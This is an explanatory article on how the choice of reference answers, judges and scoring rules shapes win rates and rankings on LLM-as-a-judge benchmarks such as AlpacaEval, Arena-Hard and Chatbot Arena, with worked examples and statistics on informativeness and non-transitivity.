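# How reference answers, system prompts and multi-turn setups change win rates on instruction-following benchmarks

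## How a win rate against reference answers is produced

Instruction-following benchmarks measure how well a language model answers open-ended requests, such as explaining a contract clause or fixing a script. Many different answers may serve the person who asked, so a program can't mark them against a key as it would a multiple-choice test. Instead, evaluators show a judge two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The judge is usually another language model, because people are slow and expensive. For AlpacaEval, a benchmark released in 2023, a thousand comparisons cost about $300 with crowd workers and under $14 with GPT-4.

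Comparing every model with every other model also takes many comparisons, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, needed 173,250 comparisons to match 22 models against each other on 750 prompts. Matching all 22 against a single opponent took 16,500. AlpacaEval and its main rival, Arena-Hard, both use a single opponent. Their designers chose a model, saved its answers to the prompts, and now measure each new model by how often a judge prefers the new model's answers to the saved ones.

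The model being tested is the candidate. A judge compares its answer to each prompt with a saved answer, called the reference answer. The model that wrote the reference answers is the reference generator, which papers also call the baseline or the anchor. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the candidate's answer.

### One prompt, from request to verdict

AlpacaEval's documentation includes an example with the prompt "How did US states get their names?" The candidate, GPT-4, writes an overview sorted by language of origin and explains the name Alabama as "plant gatherers". The reference answer explains it as "thicket clearers". An early version of GPT-4 Turbo, gpt-4-1106-preview, wrote that answer once, and it is stored in a file and compared with every candidate's answer.

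Software then inserts the prompt and both answers into a template, under labels that hide which answer is the reference, and sends it to the judge. Here the judge picked the reference answer, citing its greater detail, bold headings and wider range of examples, with no mention of the disagreement about Alabama. The software converts the chosen label into a result for the candidate, in this case a loss, and moves on to the next prompt.

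Judges also show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer for its place in the judge's prompt, regardless of its content. AlpacaEval's developers found that their judge tended to prefer whichever answer came first. To counter this, AlpacaEval shuffles the order of the answers and calls the judge once per prompt. The shuffle depends on the text of the instruction, so changing the candidate does not reshuffle the answers. Over hundreds of prompts, the advantage of going first should fall about equally on both sides.

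Arena-Hard calls the judge twice per prompt and swaps the order of the two answers between calls, as explained in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) by LMSYS, the research group behind the Chatbot Arena website (described below). If a judge always picks the first answer, its two verdicts will favor different answers and cancel out.

The form of the verdict varies too. In AlpacaEval 1, the judge chooses one answer. In AlpacaEval 2, it outputs a single token naming the better answer, and the software records the probability the judge gave to each option, so a verdict can be 0.8 as well as 1. Arena-Hard's judge picks one of five labels, from a clear win for one side through a tie to a clear win for the other. Before choosing, it is instructed to write its own answer to the prompt, compare both assistants' answers with that, correct any mistakes, and then consider whether each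 answer is helpful, relevant and concise. The preference-training paper *SP^2DPO* (2026) reprints these instructions.

### From verdicts to a percentage

Let N be the number of prompts, and let v be 1 on a prompt the candidate wins, 0 on a prompt it loses and ½ on a tie. The win rate is the average of v:

win rate = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N = (wins + ½ × ties) / N

Don-Yehiya and colleagues define the win rate this way for Arena-Hard, after collapsing the five labels to 0, 0.5 and 1. AlpacaEval 2 uses the same average, except that v can take any value between 0 and 1.

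If the candidate and the reference generator trade places, a win rate of 55% becomes 45%. A reference generator compared with itself scores exactly 50% by construction, so its row on a leaderboard reads 50.0 with no margin of error. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that any correction to the win rate should preserve both properties.

The made-up benchmark below has five prompts, each judged with the two answers in both orders. The scores are Arena-Hard's five labels written as numbers from the candidate's side: +2 for a clear win, +1 for a slight win, 0 for a tie, −1 for a slight loss and −2 for a clear loss.

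| Prompt | Candidate shown first | Candidate shown second | v, averaged over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | ½ |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | ¾ |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The last column adds up to 2.75, and 2.75 / 5 gives a win rate of 55%. On prompt 2 the judge chose whichever answer it saw first, so the candidate gets half a point. If the judge had been called only once per prompt, the result would have depended on the random order of the answers. The candidate would have scored 70% if its answer had come first on prompts 2 and 4, and 40% if it had come second on both. Chance affects a win rate much more with five prompts than with 805.

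Other rules give different percentages for the same ten verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) counts a prompt as won if the average of its two verdicts is above zero, which makes prompt 4 a full win and the win rate 60%. Arena-Hard's current scoring, as Yorke describes it, counts a clear preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. The +2 on prompt 1 is therefore counted three times, so the ten verdicts become twelve and the candidate wins 7.5 of them, or 62.5%. None of these rules is wrong, but two published win rates are comparable only if they use the same rule, prompts, reference answers and judge.

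### What each benchmark fixes

Four benchmark versions account for most of the win rates in the literature on this subject.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Reference generator | Usual judge | Judge calls per prompt | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | one, order shuffled | one |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | gpt-4-1106-preview | gpt-4-1106-preview | one, order shuffled | one |
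| Arena-Hard 1 (v0.1) | 500 | gpt-4-0314 | gpt-4-1106-preview | two, order swapped | one |
| Arena-Hard 2 (v2.0) | 500 hard, 250 creative | o3-mini (hard), gemini-2.0-flash (creative) | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | two, order swapped | one |

AlpacaEval's prompts come from five existing collections of instructions and are mostly simple. In January 2024, its developers made the benchmark harder by generating the reference answers with GPT-4 Turbo instead of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. AlpacaEval 1 and AlpacaEval 2 scores are therefore based on the same prompts but different reference answers. Since March 2024, the default score has been a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

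LMSYS built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. It sorted them into more than 4,000 topics and had language models rate the prompts on seven criteria, such as specificity and required domain knowledge. It then kept 250 high-scoring topics and drew two prompts from each. Most of the resulting 500 prompts are technical.

The second version has 500 hard prompts and adds 250 creative-writing requests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that each part has its own reference generator. A score averaged over all 750 prompts therefore mixes results against two sets of reference answers. Yorke notes that the official configuration uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge, with an adjustment for style, and that the documentation offers GPT-4.1 as an alternative, so a score labelled "Arena-Hard 2" in a results table can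 come from either judge.

MT-Bench and WildBench often appear beside these benchmarks but do not belong in the table. In MT-Bench (short for multi-turn), a GPT-4-based judge grades each answer without comparing it to another, and the usual score is the average grade. It is also small, with 160 prompts per model by LMSYS's count. WildBench uses difficult tasks from real users, and its scores can be negative. *RSI Arena* (2026) lists WildBench v2 results between −63.1 and −3.7 for the twelve models it compares. A share of prompts won cannot be negative, so these scores should not be averaged with win rates.

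### Strength scores and the human yardstick

Many leaderboards convert wins and losses into strength scores by means of the Bradley-Terry model. The model gives each system one number, s, and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two systems with equal scores each win half the time. A system with a one-point lead wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a two-point lead wins 88%. A program fits the model by searching for the scores that make the observed results most likely. The formula can also convert a win rate into a lead, so the 55% in the example above corresponds to a lead of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 points, over the reference generator.

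Arena-Hard's first version fits a Bradley-Terry model and then converts each score back into a win rate against the reference. If every candidate has been compared only with the reference generator, this changes little, because each candidate's score then follows from its own win rate and the ranking stays the same. The fit matters more when results from many different pairings have to be put on one scale.

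The model lets evaluators predict the results of comparisons that no judge has made. If one candidate scores a point above the reference generator and another scores a point below it, the model predicts that the first will beat the second 88% of the time. This prediction relies on preferences fitting on a single scale, which they do not if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Chatbot Arena (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses people's votes to compare many pairs of models with one another, rather than with a reference generator. A visitor to the website types any prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one of them, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and then learns the models' names. Visitors who cannot decide may keep chatting before they vote, so some votes rest on several turns. The site began collecting votes in April 2023 and by January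 2024 had about 240,000, from some 90,000 people, on more than 50 models. It favours the pairings that will reduce uncertainty the most, and ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes.

Only the differences between the resulting scores are meaningful, so the operator has to fix one point on the scale. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* sets the score of mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1 to 1114 and calls this anchoring. The term is confusing because an anchor in Arena-Hard is the opponent that every candidate must face. Fixing Mixtral's score shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't affect whose answers the voters compare.

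Designers of automatic benchmarks aim to reproduce the Arena ranking. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard". They write that it is the largest public collection of human judgements, but that voters may judge by surface features and that collecting live votes costs too much for everyday model development.

The usual test is to rank the same models by the benchmark and by the Arena, then compute a rank correlation. LMSYS considers this too forgiving because it ignores uncertainty in the scores. Its alternative uses only pairs of models that the Arena separates with confidence. A benchmark gains a point for each of these pairs that it ranks in the same order with confidence, loses a point for each that it reverses with confidence, and gets nothing for each that it doesn't separate with confidence.

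Both tests concern only the ranking, so a benchmark could pass either one perfectly even if every percentage on its leaderboard depended on who wrote the reference answers. AlpacaEval's developers list a related limitation, which is that checking the judge against human labels does not validate the strategy of scoring models against a reference.

### An opponent, with no claim to be right

A reference answer in AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard is the competing answer that a judge compares with the candidate's. In machine translation, by contrast, a reference is a good translation written by a person, and a system scores well by coming close to it. The benchmark does not require the reference answer to be correct, the judge is not told to trust it, and a candidate that copies it word for word earns half a point in AlpacaEval. A correct answer can lose to a fuller correct answer, and a flawed answer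 can win if the reference answer is worse. A win rate of 50% therefore means that one judge rates the candidate level with the reference generator, and does not show how many of the candidate's answers are right. Dubois and colleagues class AlpacaEval as "reference-free" evaluation for this reason, although every AlpacaEval score depends on 805 stored reference answers.

Some judges receive an answer key. For a mathematics problem, an evaluator may put a worked solution into the judge's prompt so that the judge can check both answers without having to solve the problem unaided. The worked solution is not itself one of the answers being compared. Arena-Hard's judge instead writes its own answer to use as a key, which is only as reliable as the judge. Yorke also calls this self-written answer a "reference answer", so the term's meaning can differ between papers.

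### Where the reference, the system prompt and the history enter

A benchmark's designers choose a model, the reference generator, to write the reference answers, which they usually store long before a given candidate model exists. They also choose its settings, such as the limit on answer length. AlpacaEval grew out of an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, which limited every answer to 300 tokens (word fragments). AlpacaEval's developers had the same model, text-davinci-003, write its answers again with a limit of 2,000 tokens, and they warn that results on the two sets are not comparable.

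A system prompt is text placed before the user's message that tells a model how to behave. The candidate and the reference generator may each have had one when they wrote their answers, and the judge has one too, since Arena-Hard's judging instructions are a system prompt. The candidate's system prompt is the easiest to lose track of. AlpacaEval can generate the candidate's answers itself, using a configuration file that specifies the prompt and the decoding settings (the rules for picking output text from the model's probabilities), but it also accepts a finished file that contains only the instructions and outputs. Such a file doesn't record the system prompt or which chat template the evaluator used. A chat template is the code that turns messages into the exact text a model reads, and it sometimes adds a default system prompt.

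Conversation history comes just before the last user message. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have none. Each AlpacaEval prompt is a single instruction, and LMSYS lists the lack of multi-turn interactions among Arena-Hard's limitations. In a benchmark with several turns, the evaluator can write the earlier assistant replies in advance and give every candidate the same ones (a fixed history), or let each candidate produce its own during the test (a self-generated history). With self-generated histories, the candidate and the reference generator reach the last question through different conversations, so the judge compares answers to prompts that are not quite the same.

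## Why a very strong or very weak reference separates models poorly

The choice of reference generator affects how far apart two candidates' win rates are, even if the judge's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If the reference generator beats almost every candidate, their win rates are all close to 0%, and if it loses to almost every candidate, they are all close to 100%. The candidates' expected win rates stay in the same order, but the gaps can become so small that chance reverses the observed order.

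### One difference in strength, several gaps in win rate

Take two candidates, A and B, with strength scores 0.4 apart. (The unit of these scores is the logit.) In direct comparisons A would beat B about 60% of the time. Suppose the reference generator's score lies midway between theirs, so that A leads it by 0.2 and B trails it by 0.2:

A's win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) = 55.0%

B's win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2)) = 45.0%

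Now replace the reference generator with one that is 3 logits stronger than the midpoint. A trails it by 2.8 and B by 3.2:

A's win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2.8)) = 5.7%

B's win rate = 1 / (1 + e^(3.2)) = 3.9%

The gap between A's and B's win rates has fallen from 10 points to 1.8, although neither model has changed. A reference generator 3 logits weaker than the midpoint gives win rates of 96.1% and 94.3%, also 1.8 points apart.

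The logistic curve is steepest where the model and the reference are evenly matched, and it flattens toward both ends. Its slope at a win rate of p is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and less than 0.05 at 5%. Multiplying the slope by the difference in strength between two models gives the approximate gap between their win rates.

Sampling noise also shrinks as win rates approach 0% or 100%, which partly offsets the lost separation between models. If every prompt ends in a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate over N prompts is √(p(1 − p) / N). With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, this is about 1.8 points for a candidate at 55% and 0.8 points for one at 5.7%. The standard error of the gap between two candidates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

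| Reference generator's lead over the midpoint | Win rates of A and B | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 55.0%, 45.0% | 10.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 logit | 31.0%, 23.1% | 7.9 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 logits | 14.2%, 10.0% | 4.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 logits | 5.7%, 3.9% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The gap is proportional to p(1 − p) and the noise only to its square root, so the gap shrinks faster. Between the top and bottom rows, the gap falls by a factor of 5.5 and the noise by a factor of 2.3. With the evenly matched reference generator, B would almost never come out ahead of A by luck. A reference that leads by one logit does little harm, but with the strongest one B would come out ahead about 4% of the time, and the evaluator would need about 4,500 prompts to be as sure of the order as with the evenly matched one.

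Converting the win rates back into strength scores does not help separate the models. It turns the 1.8-point gap back into 0.4 logits, but it magnifies the noise by the same factor.

The table treats the two candidates' results as independent. Both face the same prompts and the same stored answers, so they tend to win and lose together, which makes the true error of the gap somewhat smaller. The error for a single win rate matches published figures well. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which trains small models and scores them on AlpacaEval's prompts, reports standard errors of at most 1.9 points for the raw win rate. For the length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval gave errors of at most 0.26 points in the same experiments. Those smaller errors measure how well a regression fits and leave out sampling error, so treating them as the margin of error can make chance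 differences between models look real.

### Twenty-two reference generators on the same prompts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the effect of the reference model by using each of 22 models from Arena-Hard's public repository in turn to generate reference answers for the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2. Five language models served as judges: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 8B. They also compared all 231 pairs of models with every judge, for a total of 866,250 comparisons across the five judges, and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results.

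They judged a reference generator mainly by how closely its ranking matched the resulting all-pairs ranking. They also judged it against people's ranking of the same models on Chatbot Arena as of September 2025.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best reference generator was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked open model from Google, with a tau of .957. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the pool, with .818. The ranking based on Gemma's answers had 5 of 231 pairs in the wrong order, while the one based on o3's had 21.

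Tau is high when a mid-ranked model generates the reference answers and falls toward the strongest and weakest models. The pattern is loose, since 16 of the 22 models reached a tau of .879 or more with DeepSeek-V3, so an evaluator who avoids the extremes can choose fairly freely.

| Judge | All-pairs agreement, best reference | All-pairs agreement, Llama 4 Maverick | All-pairs agreement, o3 | Agreement with people, average reference | Agreement with people, o3 |
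|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | .957 | .827 | .818 | .480 | .324 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .948 | .922 | .662 | .510 | .305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .957 | .905 | .766 | .413 | .200 |
| Qwen3 235B | .965 | .827 | .801 | .415 | .295 |
| Qwen3 8B | .965 | .835 | .818 | .343 | .257 |

o3, the strongest model, ranked last of the 22 models as a reference with all five judges, by both standards. Llama 4 Maverick, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues use as their example of a weak reference generator, did badly with three judges but quite well with the two GPT-OSS judges. The o3 result is weak evidence for a general rule because it comes from one model in one pool, and o3 may be a poor reference for reasons other than its strength.

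A replication on AlpacaEval's prompts, with 11 older models and DeepSeek-V3 as judge, gives a clearer example of a weak reference performing poorly. Falcon 40B, an early open model, came last as the reference generator, with .600. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), from the model line that wrote AlpacaEval 2's reference answers, came second to last with .782. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B tied for first with .964.

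Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested whether more prompts would fix the problem by comparing rankings from random subsets of 50 to 750 prompts with human rankings. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the all-pairs ranking matched the human ranking about as well on few prompts as on many. Rankings based on one reference improved steadily with more prompts, and on average they did as well as the all-pairs ranking at around 600. The ranking based on o3 was still much worse at 750. More prompts should reduce sampling noise, so part of o3's shortfall may come from preferences that do not fit a single scale, which can change the order of candidates even with unlimited data.

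Adding more reference generators also helped. But in that experiment, a single generator picked at random reached an average tau of .92, compared with .82 for the strongest model, so an evaluator could raise tau considerably without extra work just by not using the strongest model as the reference.

### Informativeness

With o3 as the reference generator, its answer beat those of all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Since every candidate loses on these prompts, they provide little information about which candidate is better. With Llama 4 Maverick as the reference generator, the results clustered at the other extreme, where most candidates win. With Gemma 3 27B, the number of winners varied widely from prompt to prompt.

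Don-Yehiya and colleagues turn this into a measure called informativeness, the share of cases in which two candidates receive different verdicts against the same reference answer. For N prompts and M models it is:

informativeness = (number of prompt-and-pair combinations with different verdicts) / (N × M(M − 1) / 2)

Suppose a judge compares answers from 21 models with one reference answer and can only call each a win or a loss. The models form 210 pairs. If 10 models win and 11 lose, the two models get different verdicts in 10 × 11 = 110 pairs, or 52%. If only 2 win, they get different verdicts in 2 × 19 = 38 pairs, or 18%. If all 21 lose, no pair gets different verdicts.

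With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, informativeness ranged from about 45% with o3 as the reference to 61% with o3 Mini, with an average of 54%. The top value is higher than plain wins and losses allow because Arena-Hard's judge has five labels, so two candidates that both lose to the reference still receive different verdicts if one loses slightly and the other clearly. With only wins and losses, o3 would have been much less informative.

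Reference generators with higher informativeness tended to give rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking, and differences in informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in tau. An evaluator can estimate informativeness before doing a full run. Using only ten prompts and as few as three models, Don-Yehiya and colleagues obtained estimates that correlated with the full results at .86 or better, and the strongest and weakest models reliably ranked near the bottom for informativeness.

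In the example of A and B, if each prompt ends in a win or a loss, only prompts on which one of them beats the reference generator and the other does not can separate them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, and with independent results, A wins on 60% of those prompts however strong the reference generator is, because A's odds of beating it are always about 1.5 times B's. The reference generator's strength affects only how many such prompts there are. Of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, about 407 would separate A from B if the reference generator were midway between them in strength, and about 74 would if it were 3 logits stronger.

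### How many prompts a close comparison needs

A sign test can show whether one candidate is better than another, using their verdicts against a common reference. It drops the prompts on which both received the same verdict, counts how many of the rest favour the first candidate, and checks whether that count is too far above half to be luck. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts the test needs to detect a real difference 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a winner when the candidates are equal.

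If the better candidate has a share p of the informative prompts, the usual approximation for the number required is:

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

For a split of 55 to 45, this gives 617 informative prompts. Dividing by the reference generator's informativeness gives a total benchmark size of 1,012 prompts with o3 Mini (617 / 0.61) and 1,372 with o3 (617 / 0.45).

| Better candidate's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total at 61% informativeness | Total at 45% informativeness |
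|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard 2's 750 prompts are enough to detect a 60:40 split even with o3 as the reference generator, but too few to detect a 55:45 split reliably even with o3 Mini, the most informative one. Solving the same formula for p gives the smallest detectable split, which is about 55.8:44.2 with o3 Mini and 56.7:43.3 with o3. By this measure, a poor reference generator makes the benchmark modestly less sensitive, but the small number of prompts is a bigger limitation when two models are close.

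The sign test ignores how clearly each candidate won or lost, while the Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes this into account. In a simulation based on the observed verdicts, the Wilcoxon test needed 930 prompts to detect a 5-point edge at average informativeness, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. Arena-Hard 2 has fewer prompts than either test needed.

These totals are approximate because they use an informativeness averaged over all pairs of models, and two models of similar quality may receive the same verdict more or less often than an average pair. The calculation also covers only a single planned comparison. An evaluator who ranks 22 models makes 231 comparisons and will find some apparent differences by luck unless the threshold is stricter.

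### The reference compared with the judge

Evaluators usually choose the judge more carefully than the reference generator. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared how much each choice affects agreement with human rankings. When every model was compared with every other, without a single reference, tau with the human ranking ranged from .333 with Qwen3 8B as the judge to .514 with GPT-OSS 120B, a difference of .181. (The paper's text prints 1.81, evidently a misplaced decimal point.) With the judge held fixed, the best and worst reference generators differed in tau by .181 to .305, or by .162 to .295 in the paper's detailed tables.

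They conclude that the reference matters about as much as the judge, and often more. Their comparison is biased towards that conclusion because it compares the extremes of 22 reference generators with the extremes of only five judges, and a larger group will usually contain more extreme members. Standard deviations, which are less sensitive to group size, are about .07 for the judges and .04 to .07 for the reference generators, depending on the judge. The two effects are therefore of similar size, and there is no good evidence that the reference has the larger one.

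The judges were all open models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect commercial judges to behave similarly but did not test any. The judges' agreement with people was modest throughout, and even the best judge's all-pairs ranking ordered roughly one pair of models in four differently from Chatbot Arena. The study's main standard comes from a language-model judge, so using a reference generator that reproduces it closely saves money but does not make the judge more reliable.

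### A reference generator chosen after a trial run

Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues ran into this problem in *Language Model Council* (2024) and changed their reference generator. They had 20 language models answer 100 descriptions of interpersonal conflicts and then judge one another's answers. They had planned to use GPT-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4, as the common reference, and tried it on 5% of the data.

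In the first trial by Zhao and colleagues, the other models beat the reference model very often. The leading models' scores bunched together, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the reference lost so often because its answers were short, averaging 173 words although the prompt suggested a limit of 250. A second trial used Qwen-1.5-32B, which had ranked in the middle in the first trial, as the reference. It separated the models much better, and they kept it for the main experiment.

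The final scores allow a rough check with the Bradley-Terry formula. Against Qwen-1.5-32B, the top three models scored 65.6%, 59.2% and 57.5%, while GPT-4-0613 scored 26.9%. With GPT-4-0613 as the reference generator again, the formula predicts about 84% for the first model and 79% for the third, so their gap would shrink from 8 points to 5. That would make the top models harder to tell apart but not indistinguishable, and the trial used so little data that its confidence intervals were wide anyway.

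With the new reference generator, Qwen-1.5-110B ranked first, ahead of GPT-4o, although on Chatbot Arena it ranked only 20th and GPT-4o ranked first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Qwen-1.5-110B may have benefited from being compared with a smaller model from its own family. A mid-ranked reference generator helps separate models, but it may still favor some of them.

### Old references fall behind

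A good reference generator becomes less useful over time because its stored answers stay fixed while new candidates improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that a reference is "mediocre" only relative to the models under test. Evaluators therefore need a stronger reference generator to compare strong models than to compare weak ones, and they have to revise their choice as the candidates change.

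AlpacaEval has used both a weak reference and a strong one. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B on nine different sets of instructions and answers and scored the resulting models on both versions of the benchmark. Against AlpacaEval 1's reference, text-davinci-003, the nine models won between 78.5% and 91.7% of the time. Against AlpacaEval 2's reference, GPT-4 Turbo, their raw win rates were between 7.1% and 12.7%. Seven of the nine were within 1.2 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2, or about one standard error, while the same seven had spanned 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 1. Nguyen and colleagues put the AlpacaEval 2 results in an appendix because they considered the gaps too small to be significant.

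Compression explains only part of that change. Win rates near 88% and near 12% are equally far from 50%, where the curve is equally flat, so the spreads would have been similar if the results had followed a Bradley-Terry model exactly. In logits, the nine models spanned 1.1 against text-davinci-003 and 0.6 against GPT-4 Turbo. The judge also changed, from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the narrowing this caused.

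Since then, candidates have overtaken the second reference generator too. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, report length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for ten chat models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

| Candidate | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0% |
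| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% |

Qwen 3 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, now wins about half the time against the stored answers of GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in late 2023. GPT-4 Turbo is therefore a good reference for open models of about that size, but a weak one for the strongest candidates. At a win rate of 83.5%, the curve relating strength to win rate is only a little over half as steep as at 50%, so a small difference in strength changes the win rate by only about half as much.

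That flattening cannot explain the tie between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1. At win rates that high, a gap of 0.1 points corresponds to less than 0.01 logits, so this judge rated the two models about equal. The judge was GPT-4.1 itself, so its ratings of its own answers call for some caution. A better-matched reference generator would not remove that problem.

The fixed opponent in Arena-Hard's first version, GPT-4-0314, also became too weak over time. When LMSYS released the benchmark in April 2024, it separated models better than MT-Bench. Newer models later pulled well ahead of GPT-4-0314, as shown in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a public table of the benchmark's verdicts on 72 models. On a scale from 0 for a clear loss to 1 for a clear win, o1-mini averaged .79 and o1-preview .78, and the next three models averaged .716, .715 and .714. With 500 prompts, the standard error of such an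 average could be as large as .02, so the differences among those three are too small to rank them.

Arena-Hard 2 uses a stronger reference than the first version. Its reference generator for the 500 hard prompts, o3 Mini, was the most informative of the 22 in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, so it was an excellent choice for models of that generation. It suits small open models less well. *JudgeArena* (2026) tested several, most with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, and each scored lower on Arena-Hard 2 than on any other English benchmark, even Qwen3.5-9B, which ranked first on every one. The lower scores mean that the reference answers have a larger lead, since hard prompts alone do not lower a win rate when the reference generator has to answer them too.

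The two halves of Arena-Hard 2 can also compress the same candidate's results to different degrees. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports style-adjusted scores for the open model Athene-V2-Chat of 24.2% on creative writing and 14.3% on hard prompts. Because the win-rate curve is steeper at 24.2% than at 14.3%, the same small improvement in strength would add about one and a half times as many points on creative writing as on hard prompts.

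Strong reference generators are still common. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, for its Arena-Hard experiments and described a strong baseline as part of the method. A candidate's win rate against a leading model is easy to understand and shows how close the candidate has come to that model, but it is a poor way to compare two candidates that are both far behind.

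Live arenas avoid the problem by changing the opponents. Partway through its human evaluation, *RSI Arena* began sending more battles to pairs of models with close ratings.

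## When changing the reference changes the ranking

A reference generator that is too strong or too weak narrows the gap between two candidates' win rates, so chance can put them in the wrong order. If the judge's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, more prompts will correct the order, because the stronger candidate has the higher expected win rate against any reference generator. The expected order can depend on the reference only if the preferences are non-transitive, meaning that no single scale of strength can reproduce them.

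### A reversal with a consistent judge

Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, 55 about code and 45 about prose. On the code prompts, the judge ranks model B first, model A second and model C third. On the prose prompts, B always comes last, while A comes first on 25 and C on 20.

| Candidate | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 80% |
| B | 55% | 50% | 55% |
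| C | 20% | 45% | 50% |

With C's answers as the reference, A leads B by 25 points. With A's or B's answers as the reference, A trails B by 5 points. More prompts in the same proportions would not change either result. From the results against C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A beats B 77% of the time, but A wins 45%.

The ranking changes in this example because B beats both A and C narrowly, while A beats C by a wide margin. The judge made no mistakes and had a clear order on every prompt, and the pairwise results do not form a cycle.

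A judge that ranks the models consistently on each prompt can also produce a full cycle across prompts. If its order is A, B, C on a third of the prompts, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this old result from social choice theory to language models, and argues that a mixture of coherent orderings may explain preferences that look inconsistent.

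### Measuring non-transitivity on AlpacaEval

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for non-transitivity on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare the stored answers of 20 models, covering all 190 pairs of models. They showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the four resulting probabilities. They also tried a weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on four selected triplets of models.

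Their hard measure is the percentage of prompts on which the three verdicts for a triplet fit no ordering of the answers. A probability between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie. Three comparisons with three possible outcomes each give 27 combinations, of which 13 fit some ordering and 14 do not. The 14 include full cycles and cases where A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

The hard measure ignores how far the judge leans, so a probability of 0.47 counts as the same loss as a probability of 0. The soft measure of Xu and colleagues uses the size of each preference. It converts each probability p into a lead in strength, ln(p / (1 − p)), and predicts each comparison from the other two:

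predicted lead of A over B = lead of A over C − lead of B over C

It then turns the predicted lead back into a probability and compares it with the observed probability using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance measure that is zero when the two agree. The score is the average over the three pairs and all the prompts. This is stricter than the hard measure because it can register a deviation even when the order of the three answers is clear.

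| Triplet | GPT-4 Turbo: hard | Hard, no tie band | Soft | GPT-3.5 Turbo: hard | Hard, no tie band | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral 7B (far apart) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 0.112 | 21.37% | 1.12% | 0.265 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 0.134 | 22.48% | 0.25% | 0.259 |
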